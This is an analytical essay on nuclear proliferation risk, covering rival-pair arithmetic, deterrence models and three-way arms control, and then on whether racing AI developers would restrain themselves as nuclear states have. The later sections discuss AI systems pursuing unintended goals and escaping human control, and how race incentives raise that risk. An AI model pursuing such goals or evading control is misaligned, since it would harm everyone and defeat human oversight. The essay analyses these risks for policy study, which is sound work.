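Dividing three by the number of years gives almost the same answer.

By this test, the years since 1945 are compatible with an annual risk of nuclear use of 3.6 per cent and with one of 0.1 per cent. The higher risk would mean an 84 per cent chance of nuclear use within the next 50 years, and the lower a 5 per cent chance.

The limits are looser for shorter periods. India and Pakistan have gone 28 years without nuclear use since their tests in 1998, which gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the yearly chance of use. The world has had nine nuclear states only since North Korea's first test in 2006, and those 20 years give a limit of about 14 per cent. If the danger depends on the number of nuclear states, not all of the 81 years without nuclear use are evidence about the present.

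The 81 years without nuclear use are some evidence that the yearly risk is low. Someone who in 1945 thought yearly risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about two to one, because the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is 44 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower. But it would take almost 3,000 years without nuclear use to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 per cent.

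### Luck or caution?

Narang and Sagan think that the newer nuclear states have escaped escalation largely through luck rather than the skill these states believe they have. Some people who managed earlier crises also thought the risk of war was high. Bunn cites John F. Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. If Kennedy was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear war in each of the 81 years.

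But Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war was partly a guess about his own decisions. A leader who thinks war is that likely has a strong reason to compromise, and compromising makes war less likely than he thought. Optimists can therefore accept that the crisis felt terrifying and still deny that the world was lucky to avoid war. Near misses do not settle the question either, because nobody knows how dangerous each one was.

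Survivors also see a biased sample. A war large enough to destroy civilization would have left nobody to do these calculations, so anyone who can do them will find that no such war has happened. The bias is much smaller for limited nuclear use, such as a few bombs in Korea or Kashmir, which most of the world would have survived and remembered.

The danger is concentrated in crises, so a constant yearly risk is a simplification. India and Pakistan have had six serious crises in 28 years, or about one every five years. Their average risk has been about 0.1 per cent a year if each crisis had a 0.5 per cent chance of turning nuclear, and about 2 per cent a year if each had a 10 per cent chance. Bunn therefore argues that preventing crises is the most important step, and he thinks prevention depends more on foreign policy in general than on deterrence.

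### Counting pairs

Each of *n* nuclear states could in principle fight any of the other *n* − 1. Multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2.

Two nuclear states make 1 pair, nine make 36, and fifteen would make 105. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states because each new state forms a pair with every existing one.

Most of these pairs are harmless. Britain and France are not going to fight each other, and Israel has no obvious quarrel with India. The danger depends more on the number of rival pairs, meaning two nuclear-armed states that might plausibly fight. Five stand out today: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with China and Pakistan. A longer list might include Russia and China, which Talmadge describes as wary of each other, or Russia with Britain and France.

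Suppose each rival pair has a 0.1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. One pair then has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years. For five pairs the chance is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22 per cent,

because five pairs over 50 years make 250 pair-years.

The number of rival pairs in a world of fifteen nuclear states would depend on which states had armed. If each state had as many nuclear rivals on average as nuclear states have now, there would be about 8 pairs. If the same share of all pairs were rivals as now, about one in seven, there would be about 15.

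| Rival pairs | Chance of nuclear war in 50 years, at 0.1% a year per pair | Yearly risk per pair that would keep the total at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 33% | 0.06% |
| 15 | 53% | 0.03% |

The last column shows how much the risk per rival pair would have to fall to keep the total risk from rising. If the number of pairs triples, the risk per pair has to fall by two-thirds.

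An Iranian bomb would create at least two new rival pairs, one with Israel and one with the United States. Going from five pairs to seven would raise the total risk unless the average risk per pair fell by at least 29 per cent. Even if the new pairs were safer than the existing average, they would do little to make India and Pakistan more careful with each other. A Canadian bomb would add few or no rival pairs, so counting only the number of nuclear states would miss the difference between the two cases.

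The figure of 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. The five pairs have together gone about 215 pair-years without nuclear use, counting each pair from the year its second member tested a weapon and using 1998 for India. If all five are equally dangerous, the upper limit on the risk for each pair is about 1.4 per cent a year, fourteen times the figure in the table.

### What the arithmetic assumes

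The table treats the pairs as independent, so a war or crisis in one pair has no effect on the others. If their dangers rose and fell together, the chance of any nuclear war would be lower, but a war would be more likely to spread. In the extreme case, where either all five pairs had a nuclear war in the same year or none did, the chance of a nuclear war over 50 years would be only 5 per cent, but it would involve six of the nine nuclear states.

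The first use of a nuclear weapon could also change how governments behave. It might frighten others into settling their disputes, or persuade them that they could get away with using one too. This makes the number of later wars very hard to estimate, though it does not affect the chance of a first one.

The assumption that every pair carries equal risk matters less for the present total. If one pair had a yearly risk of 0.4 per cent and the other four had 0.025 per cent each, the chance over 50 years would still be about 22 per cent. The assumption matters a great deal for predictions, because a new nuclear state with one bitter enemy could add more danger than one with several mild rivals.

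Rivals might also become less dangerous to one another as their number grows, because no government can concentrate on all of them. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, made this argument about great powers in the 1960s. To give it the best chance, suppose that every pair is a rival pair and that the risk per pair falls in exact proportion to the number of opponents each state has, so that it equals *c* / (*n* − 1) for some constant *c*. The total risk is then roughly

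*n*(*n* − 1) / 2 × *c* / (*n* − 1) = *nc* / 2.

The total danger still grows, though more slowly than the number of pairs, and nine states would be 4.5 times as dangerous as two. Waltz, however, thought divided attention would do harm because distracted governments miscalculate. This was one of his reasons for preferring two great powers to several.

### A model in which the risk falls to zero

Some theorists expect the danger to fall once enough states have nuclear weapons. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has the bomb, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. Under this assumption, the chance of a conflict turning nuclear first rises as nuclear weapons spread, then falls, and reaches zero when every country has them.

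Counting pairs of countries shows why the curve has this shape. If *n* of *N* countries have the bomb, there are *n*(*N* − *n*) mixed pairs, in which one country has it and the other does not. This number is highest when half the countries have the bomb and zero when all do.

The table applies this to an imaginary world of 20 countries, with the risk from one mixed pair set at 1. In the second column, pairs of nuclear states carry no risk, as Bueno de Mesquita and Riker assume. The other two columns relax that assumption.

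| Countries with the bomb | No risk between nuclear states | A tenth of the risk of a mixed pair | The same risk as a mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 36.1 | 37 |
| 5 | 75 | 76 | 85 |
| 10 | 100 | 104.5 | 145 |
| 15 | 75 | 85.5 | 180 |
| 20 | 0 | 19 | 190 |

How the danger changes depends almost entirely on how safe pairs of nuclear states are. If they are perfectly safe, the danger disappears once every state has nuclear weapons, but if they are as risky as pairs in which only one state has them, the danger is greatest at that point.

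Even on the most favourable assumption, the world has far too few nuclear states to be on the falling part of the curve. The United Nations has 193 members, so nine nuclear states form 1,656 mixed pairs with the rest. Fifteen would form 2,670, and the number would keep rising until about 96 countries had nuclear weapons. An optimist who accepts the model in this simple form should therefore expect the next few nuclear states to make the world more dangerous.

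Bueno de Mesquita and Riker had a narrower policy in mind, as the word "selective" suggests. They concluded that one-sided nuclear power might be more dangerous than proliferation. Giving a bomb to a country that already faces a nuclear-armed enemy turns that mixed pair into one in which both sides are armed. But it also creates new mixed pairs with the country's unarmed neighbours, so the policy helps only if the first enmity is by far the most dangerous.

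They thought the evidence supported their assumption about nuclear pairs, but Bell and Miller later found no significant reduction in war between nuclear states.

The history of nuclear use is just as hard to fit to the model. The only nuclear attacks, in 1945, were against a country without the bomb, but nuclear states have since lost wars to countries without the bomb and not used their own. The Cuban crisis and the India–Pakistan crises involved nuclear weapons on both sides, while the scare over Ukraine in 2022 did not. Nothing in this history shows that the risk between two nuclear states is zero, and the model holds only if that risk is very close to zero.

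### More deterrence, but also more accidents

Other countries' weapons may also deter a potential attacker. A government planning to attack one nuclear state has to consider whether another will intervene or take advantage of it afterwards. Talmadge cites Intriligator and Brito's *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981) for the view that this uncertainty should make rational governments much less willing to start a conflict. On this view, the spread of nuclear weapons can make deliberate war less likely long before every country is armed.

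The same two economists later warned against drawing firm conclusions from such models. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) points out that the theory must establish both that each government becomes more cautious and by how much.

Suppose each of nine nuclear states has a 0.05 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in a given year, for a total of about 0.45 per cent. Then a tenth state joins and all ten become more careful. If each state's chance falls by 5 per cent, the total rises to 0.475 per cent. If it falls by 15 per cent, the total drops to 0.425 per cent. A fall of 10 per cent would leave the total unchanged, and no theory of deterrence is precise enough to predict whether the real fall would be larger or smaller.

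Brito and Intriligator thought most models in economics and political science had this weakness. They also thought that proliferation would probably affect the risk of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent acts. Caution about starting wars does not prevent a faulty computer chip or a disobedient officer from causing one. If each nuclear state carries the same risk of an accident, going from nine states to fifteen raises the total risk by two-thirds, whoever their enemies are.

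The formal models therefore do little to settle the dispute between Waltz and Sagan. Waltz's conclusion follows from assuming that nuclear states almost never fight each other, and Sagan's from assuming that accidents matter most. The models do help show how strong each assumption has to be to support its conclusion.

### The bystander who wins

Counting pairs also leaves out how a third state can affect the other two. Talmadge gives an example in which states A, B and C have 25 nuclear weapons each. A and B fight, leaving A with ten weapons and B with two. With only two nuclear states, A would have come out ahead. With three, C comes out ahead by staying out of the war, because it still has 25 weapons, more than twice as many as A and B together, and may now be able to coerce both.

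Talmadge expects rational leaders to foresee this and to be more careful about starting a war. American officials did foresee it. In 1972, when China's arsenal was still small and crude, they wanted an option to strike China during a war with the Soviet Union so that China could not emerge as "the dominant nuclear power". The United States later held back some weapons for this purpose. Soviet negotiators hinted in early arms control talks that the Soviet Union would also need a reserve because of China.

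These records are better evidence of larger arsenals than of greater caution. The planners added targets rather than concluding that a war with the Soviet Union had become unthinkable. Fear of the bystander may also have made political leaders more careful, but the documents Talmadge cites do not show this.

A bystander might also gain less from other countries' wars than weapon counts alone would suggest. Bunn mentions modelling suggesting that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a "nuclear fall", a milder version of the global cooling known as nuclear winter. If so, a country far from the fighting could keep all its missiles and still lose much of its harvest. That would give bystanders a reason to stop other countries' wars, but only if their leaders believed the modelling.

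A more reckless bystander, state C, might try to start the war between A and B. The American strategist Henry Rowen called this danger "catalytic nuclear war". For example, C could fake an attack on A or stage an incident that A would blame on B. Talmadge considers this possible but does not predict it. C would be taking an enormous risk, because it would be ruined if either side discovered the trick or attacked everyone it distrusted.

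Honest mistakes about who has attacked seem more likely with more nuclear states. Cyberattacks are especially hard to trace, and a new nuclear state may have bombs for years before it has good equipment for identifying an attacker. Talmadge asks whether a nuclear-armed Saudi Arabia could tell an Iranian cyberattack on its command system from an Israeli one. Confusion over who attacked the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq in 2019 lasted a long time, even though that attack left physical wreckage to examine.

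### Two crises at once in 1969

When there are only two nuclear rivals, each can usually assume that the other's military preparations are aimed at it, but a third rival can make that assumption badly wrong.

In the autumn of 1969, the Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear sites after fighting on their border. Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert at the same time, hoping that Moscow would notice and press North Vietnam to make concessions. Soviet leaders did notice, but they don't seem to have connected the alert with Vietnam. When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, met Nixon and Kissinger that October, he offered nothing new on the war and warned them against using China to put pressure on Moscow. Talmadge thinks Soviet leaders may have taken the alert as a warning to leave China alone.

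American officials were no better informed. China put its own nuclear forces on alert because its leaders feared a Soviet attack, but Kissinger and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wondered whether it was reacting to the United States. China's leaders also believed, wrongly, that Washington supported the Soviet Union and was waiting to join the war late on the winning side. Three times they convinced themselves that an attack was imminent.

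The confusion did no harm, and it may have helped if it made the Soviet Union back away from its threats. Waltz would expect uncertainty to have that effect. But China could not detect the American alert. If it had, its leaders would probably have taken it as proof of the plot they already suspected. Commercial satellites and social media make a government less likely to miss such an alert today.

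China kept its distance from both superpowers for only a few years during the Cold War, and these two crises happened in those years. One case isn't enough to show how often crises will overlap, but all the large nuclear powers now act independently, and their rivalries are long-standing.

Overlapping crises can also be harder to end. If China faced the United States and India at once, it might refuse to lower its readiness in a deal with the United States because doing so would leave it exposed to India. India might raise its own alert level as a precaution after seeing Chinese missiles move, and China could then suspect that India and the United States were working together, even if none of the three wanted a war.

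### From Washington to Islamabad

Arms races can spread in a similar way. The United States points to China's growing arsenal as a reason to modernize its own forces. China is building up partly because American weapons might be able to destroy much of its arsenal, and because Washington has never accepted being vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. But Chinese missiles that are harder for the United States to destroy are also harder for India to destroy, and many could reach India.

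India has responded with better missiles and submarines. These are meant for China, but they also improve India's ability to attack Pakistan's nuclear forces. That gives Pakistan a reason to enlarge its arsenal, which gives India another reason to improve its forces and China another reason to worry about India. Such a race can develop without any of the four governments intending to compete with all the others.

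North Korea's arsenal of about 60 warheads can also indirectly encourage China to add to its 620. South Korea and Japan want more American protection from North Korea's weapons, and the United States has placed missile defences in the region. Washington describes these defences as protection against North Korea, but many people in China fear that they could stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike.

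Talmadge admits that this picture is simplified and that each country also has domestic reasons to build weapons. Some links in the chain are also weaker than others. China's arsenal has grown rapidly since 2020, but estimates of Pakistan's have stayed at about 170 warheads for several years, and Pakistan has put much of its recent effort into conventional missiles. So far the chain has affected the kinds of weapons that India and Pakistan build more than the number of warheads they have.

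Larger arsenals bring back the organizational dangers that worried Sagan, and a missile that can destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos gives that enemy a reason to fire early. The pair arithmetic leaves out both effects because it assumes a constant risk per pair. If rivalries intensify one another, each new rival pair may make the existing ones more dangerous.

### Arms control among three states

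Three states may find no force levels that suit them all, while two can agree to have equal forces at any level. Bunn asks whether the United States needs to be ready to fight Russia and China together. SIPRI estimates that those two have 5,020 usable warheads between them and the United States has 3,700, so matching both would take another 1,320. But Russia could make the same argument about the United States and China. If each of the three insisted on having at least as many weapons as the other two combined, they could all be satisfied only if none of them had any.

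Talmadge's explanation is more political. A government will not agree with one rival to cut its arsenal unless its other rivals accept limits too, so every additional rival can block an agreement. Allies can also make restraint harder. In the late 1970s, European fears that arms control would weaken American protection helped bring new American missiles to Europe. The United States has not promised never to use nuclear weapons first, partly because of South Korea and Japan.

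According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits of New START, which expired in February, while the two countries worked out a replacement. His administration wants an agreement that includes China, but in early December it was not negotiating with Russia or China.

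Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held a summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The day before, Averre (2026) predicted in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that there would be no grand bargain, since the three governments had not agreed on what to negotiate about. The leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated the 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They set out no steps to limit their arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

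Xi's published remarks gave one small sign of movement by leaving out China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will discuss arms control. But Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its build-up. He said a country needs only "about ten", the number Waltz had suggested for a new nuclear state, but that deep American cuts would be hard for him.

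It is easier to start talks about nuclear risk than to reach limits on weapons through them. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held a formal dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible result on arms control. China and the United States last met formally on arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Their officials have met quietly this year, but the subject was American accusations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

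The Arms Control Association proposes that the five states freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would avoid the argument over who should match whom, but it would leave China with about a sixth as many usable warheads as the United States. It would also not cover India, so China would have to accept a fixed arsenal while a nuclear-armed neighbour could keep building.

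## Do competing AI developers face the same kind of danger?

Nuclear states have a selfish reason for restraint, because a nuclear war could destroy the country that started it. Some people expect similar self-interest to restrain the companies and governments building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They usually have in mind a catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue goals nobody intended and nobody can stop them. The developers would probably die with everyone else, so they should refuse to take a serious risk of it, however fiercely they compete.

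Such a catastrophe would be a shared downside, because it would harm all the competitors, including whoever caused it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists a shared downside as one of five conditions that help AI companies cooperate on safety. The other four are that companies trust one another, gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little when only a rival is careless, and gain little by being careless themselves. A shared downside could therefore fail to restrain anyone if the other conditions are missing.

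### Building the bomb and using it

States have been much more restrained in using nuclear weapons than in building them. The comparison with AI therefore depends on whether developing a powerful system is more like building a bomb or more like setting one off.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the website LessWrong, argues that racing to develop AI is more like setting off a nuclear bomb than building one. In the post's example, a bomb costs 1 to build, and a country that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. Building is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Attacking a rival that can retaliate is different, because neither country wants to strike unless it expects the other to. The post compares AI development to such an attack because an uncontrollable system could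 kill the people who built it.

Nuclear weapons can protect a state for decades without ever being fired, but a developer gets little from an AI system that it never runs. If it avoided the danger by not running the system, it would also give up most of the benefit.

The closest nuclear parallel may be the fear among some American scientists, before the first atomic test, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. The physicist Arthur Compton later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The scientists took this shared danger seriously even while racing a feared enemy, and they went ahead after calculating from physics that it was tiny. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

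### How the dangers differ

| | Using a nuclear weapon | Racing to build more powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | An enemy that chooses to retaliate | The developer's own system, or a rival's, going wrong |
| Cost of restraint | Usually small | Profit and position |
| Knowledge of the harm | Clear since 1945 | Experts disagree |
| Visibility | Nobody could miss it | A developer might pass a dangerous point without noticing |
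| Cost of entry | Scarce material and years of work | Enormous computing power to lead, much less to follow |
| Who decides | Governments, with no authority above them | Mostly companies, with governments above them |

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a loss of control would threaten a developer and its rivals alike, unlike a nuclear threat. In the rule for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *G*, an enemy can raise *p*, the probability of retaliation, by hiding its missiles. In AI, *p* is the probability that a system fails disastrously. A developer can lower it through safety work, but may wrongly believe it has done so. A careful developer could also die because a rival was careless, whereas a state can avoid provoking nuclear retaliation by not using nuclear weapons.

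The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons and remained a superpower. An AI company that paused might lose much more of its position. Askell and colleagues noted that the first company to develop a technology can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers, and can win customers who then find it costly to switch. They also cited research suggesting that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's work. If that is true of AI, a pause would set a company back less than developers fear.

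AI developers also have no obvious point at which to stop, because a company can nearly always sell a better system, whereas Waltz could tell a new nuclear state to stop at about ten warheads. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves.

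Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb does, but estimates of the danger from AI vary. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The LessWrong post reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". Two developers who consider a catastrophe equally bad may therefore make opposite decisions because one thinks it less likely.

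The harm may also come long after the profit. Grace, in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks*, imagines a coal company whose AI system is very good at mining coal. The system makes money for the company at first, but harms the company and everyone else if it later gains enough power to mine destructively. By contrast, a leader who fires a nuclear missile could expect retaliation within hours.

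American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles in paper filters. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, probably nothing similar will reveal the first superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people at every intellectual task. Even the developer may not be sure when it has built one, so self-interest may not stop a company from doing so.

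Rivals would also find it hard to check on one another. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to see many of a country's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), are more hopeful about an agreement that covers only superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which are easy to tell from ordinary ones. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread the work over many smaller sites or needed far less computing power.

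Computing power is also the main obstacle for newcomers. Horowitz and Kahn note that one Taiwanese company makes most cutting-edge chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have taken many restricted chips into China, and better software reduces the number of chips needed. Anyone who obtains a finished AI model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) described AI development as spread across tens of firms and countries. That count includes many developers who are well behind the leaders and may not yet be able to build the most dangerous systems.

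### When would self-interest favour restraint?

Suppose a developer gains 5 by racing and loses 100 in a catastrophe. If racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk, its expected loss is

0.10 × 100 = 10,

which outweighs the gain, so restraint pays. Now suppose that rivals will race anyway, and that the developer's own share of the risk is only 2 points. Stopping would save it an expected loss of 2 and cost it 5, so racing pays.

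If five developers reason this way and each adds 2 points, each faces an expected loss of 10 to gain 5. All five would be better off if they all stopped, but none would benefit from stopping alone. They could therefore cause a catastrophe even if they all agreed on how terrible it would be.

The same reasoning can apply to individual employees. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone but thinks resigning would hardly change the odds. Staying brings a very large salary and a chance of power if the worst does not happen.

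A company may also ignore some of the harm it could cause. Askell and colleagues thought companies might give too little weight to the worst outcomes because a company can't lose more money than it has. The loss of 100 in the example includes only the developer's own losses. The public bears most of the harm and gets little of the profit, so it would want developers to stop at a much lower risk.

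*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general rule for when two rivals could both keep to a pause. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, neither has a reason to break the pause when the risk from building is above

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. By their own estimates, some leading developers should therefore prefer a pause that everyone keeps. But the rule applies only while the rival is also pausing. In the post's model, only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, so joining a race already under way does not add to the danger.

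### How bad would it be to lose?

Governments may also race because they fear defeat as much as catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of a fatal loss of control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Because the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, building looks safer, even though it puts all of humanity at risk.

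Katzke and Futerman did not conclude that a race was inevitable. They thought that both governments would rather neither built superintelligence, and would race only if they distrusted each other. In their example, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t*, it should hold back too when

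10*t* > 2*t* + (1 − *t*), or *t* > 1/9 ≈ 11 per cent.

So a fairly unreliable inspection system might be good enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is dangerous even for the winner.

The result depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to being left behind. If that outcome were worth −50, a government would have to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes roughly this view, arguing that governments will race even when they know the technology is unsafe, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize.

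The political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from outside networks. If he is right, a country with a secure second-strike capability could fall behind in AI without being at its rival's mercy. Nuclear deterrence would then make it safer for the United States and China to show restraint in AI. However, their leaders would have to believe that deterrence would hold, and it would not protect a company from losing its business to a competitor.

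### Advantages that nuclear states did not have

AI developers have some advantages over nuclear states. Only a few companies and countries can compete at the frontier of AI, so an agreement would need fewer signatures than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

AI companies are also subject to governments. No authority can order the United States and Russia to disarm, but a government can make all the AI companies in its territory follow the same rules, so a careful company need not fear a careless domestic competitor. Askell and colleagues cite the American nuclear power industry, which has its own organization to inspect plants and share good practice. They thought this had worked better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator could punish companies that ignored the organization. But national rules do less to restrain foreign competitors, and an AI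 company can move abroad more easily than a power station can.

An AI developer can become more careful without making a credible threat against a rival. A nuclear state, by contrast, has to convince its rivals that it would retaliate, which gives it reasons to keep missiles ready and to look willing to take risks. An AI developer can also keep competing in other ways, since cooperation on safety might mean longer testing rather than a complete halt.

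One developer's restraint might also influence others. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments and rivals would take notice if a hugely valuable company closed because it thought its product might kill everyone. In the earlier example, suppose that stopping removes the company's own 2 points of risk and makes others careful enough to remove 4 more. The company then gives up a gain of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 6, so stopping is the better choice. But rivals might instead hire its staff and take its customers, and no leading company has tested this by shutting down.

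### Do the nuclear findings apply to AI?

Sagan's findings about organizations probably apply best to AI developers, because they do not depend on retaliation. An AI company whose leaders fear a catastrophe could still cause one if its staff pursue a narrow target, hide mistakes or rely on several safeguards with the same weakness. The most effective nuclear precaution, keeping warheads in storage, made accidents less likely in India and Pakistan, but it is harder for an AI company to copy because the company earns money by keeping its systems running. But AI companies see many small failures and can learn from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals for AI companies to report accidents and near misses, as nuclear power stations and airlines do.

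The learning hypothesis is less reassuring for AI. The bomb's basic effect has not changed since 1945, so leaders had decades to learn what they could not do with it. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage warned that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. Precautions that worked for one system may fail with a more capable one. A frightening accident might make executives more careful, as the Cuban crisis seems to have made Khrushchev, but a long series of minor failures could convince them that failures are harmless.

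The nuclear taboo would be the hardest to reproduce. People can object to every nuclear explosion, but AI has so many ordinary uses that a taboo would have to cover something narrower, such as building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This opposition has come much earlier than opposition to the atomic bomb did, since most Americans at first approved of the 1945 bombings. But, as with nuclear use, many of them might drop their objection if the stakes seemed high enough, for example if China seemed about to win the race to build superintelligence.

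### Is the nuclear analogy worth using?

Horowitz and Kahn think the analogy does more harm than good. They argue that the nuclear inspection system works because a few countries can control plutonium and enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent. In their view, an agency modelled on the IAEA would raise false hopes and take effort away from more practical rules for particular uses, such as those that already govern aircraft and medicines. The *Bulletin* article similarly recommended focusing on norms of responsible behaviour rather than trying to stop AI from spreading. These are strong objections to copying nuclear treaties, but they do not settle whether fear of a catastrophe could restrain the leading developers.

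Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and defended the comparison even where the two technologies differ. Hatz argued that researchers can take useful concepts from it, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance. Researchers have concluded that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would probably be rejected too. Hatz's defence is convincing for uses like this one, which don't assume that AI developers will be as restrained as nuclear states have been.

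Other parts of nuclear history may fit AI better than deterrence does. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. Nuclear winter would be a shared danger, because the attacker's own harvests could fail even if nobody fired back. But scientists described it only in the early 1980s, when the superpowers could already destroy each other. The long peace therefore offers little evidence about whether a shared danger would restrain rivals who faced no threat of retaliation.

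## Does restraint weaken as more AI developers compete?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The teams cannot retaliate against one another, and a disaster would be equally bad for all of them, but each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions.

### When carelessness helps a team win

| Variable | Meaning |
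|---|---|
| *n* | Number of teams |
| *c* | A team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ |
| *s* | The safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| *e* | Enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |

The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 therefore beats a more capable but more careful team with 1.0 and 0.8. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 in a disaster.

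Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*),

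up to a maximum of 1. If µ and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so its own precautions are less likely to matter.

The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a milder rivalry, with *e* = 0.5. It shows the risk of disaster.

| Whose capability each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
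|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner of a five-team race is less likely to be weak than the winner of a smaller race.

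When every team's capability is public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second team. Its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means an 80 per cent risk of disaster and a lead of 0.5 means no risk. Adding teams makes a close race more likely. Real AI companies can learn a lot about one another from released products and published test scores, so they are probably closer to this case than to the others.

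Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should merge or build trust. They left out governments and assumed that only the winner could cause a disaster.

### How much would a common rule help?

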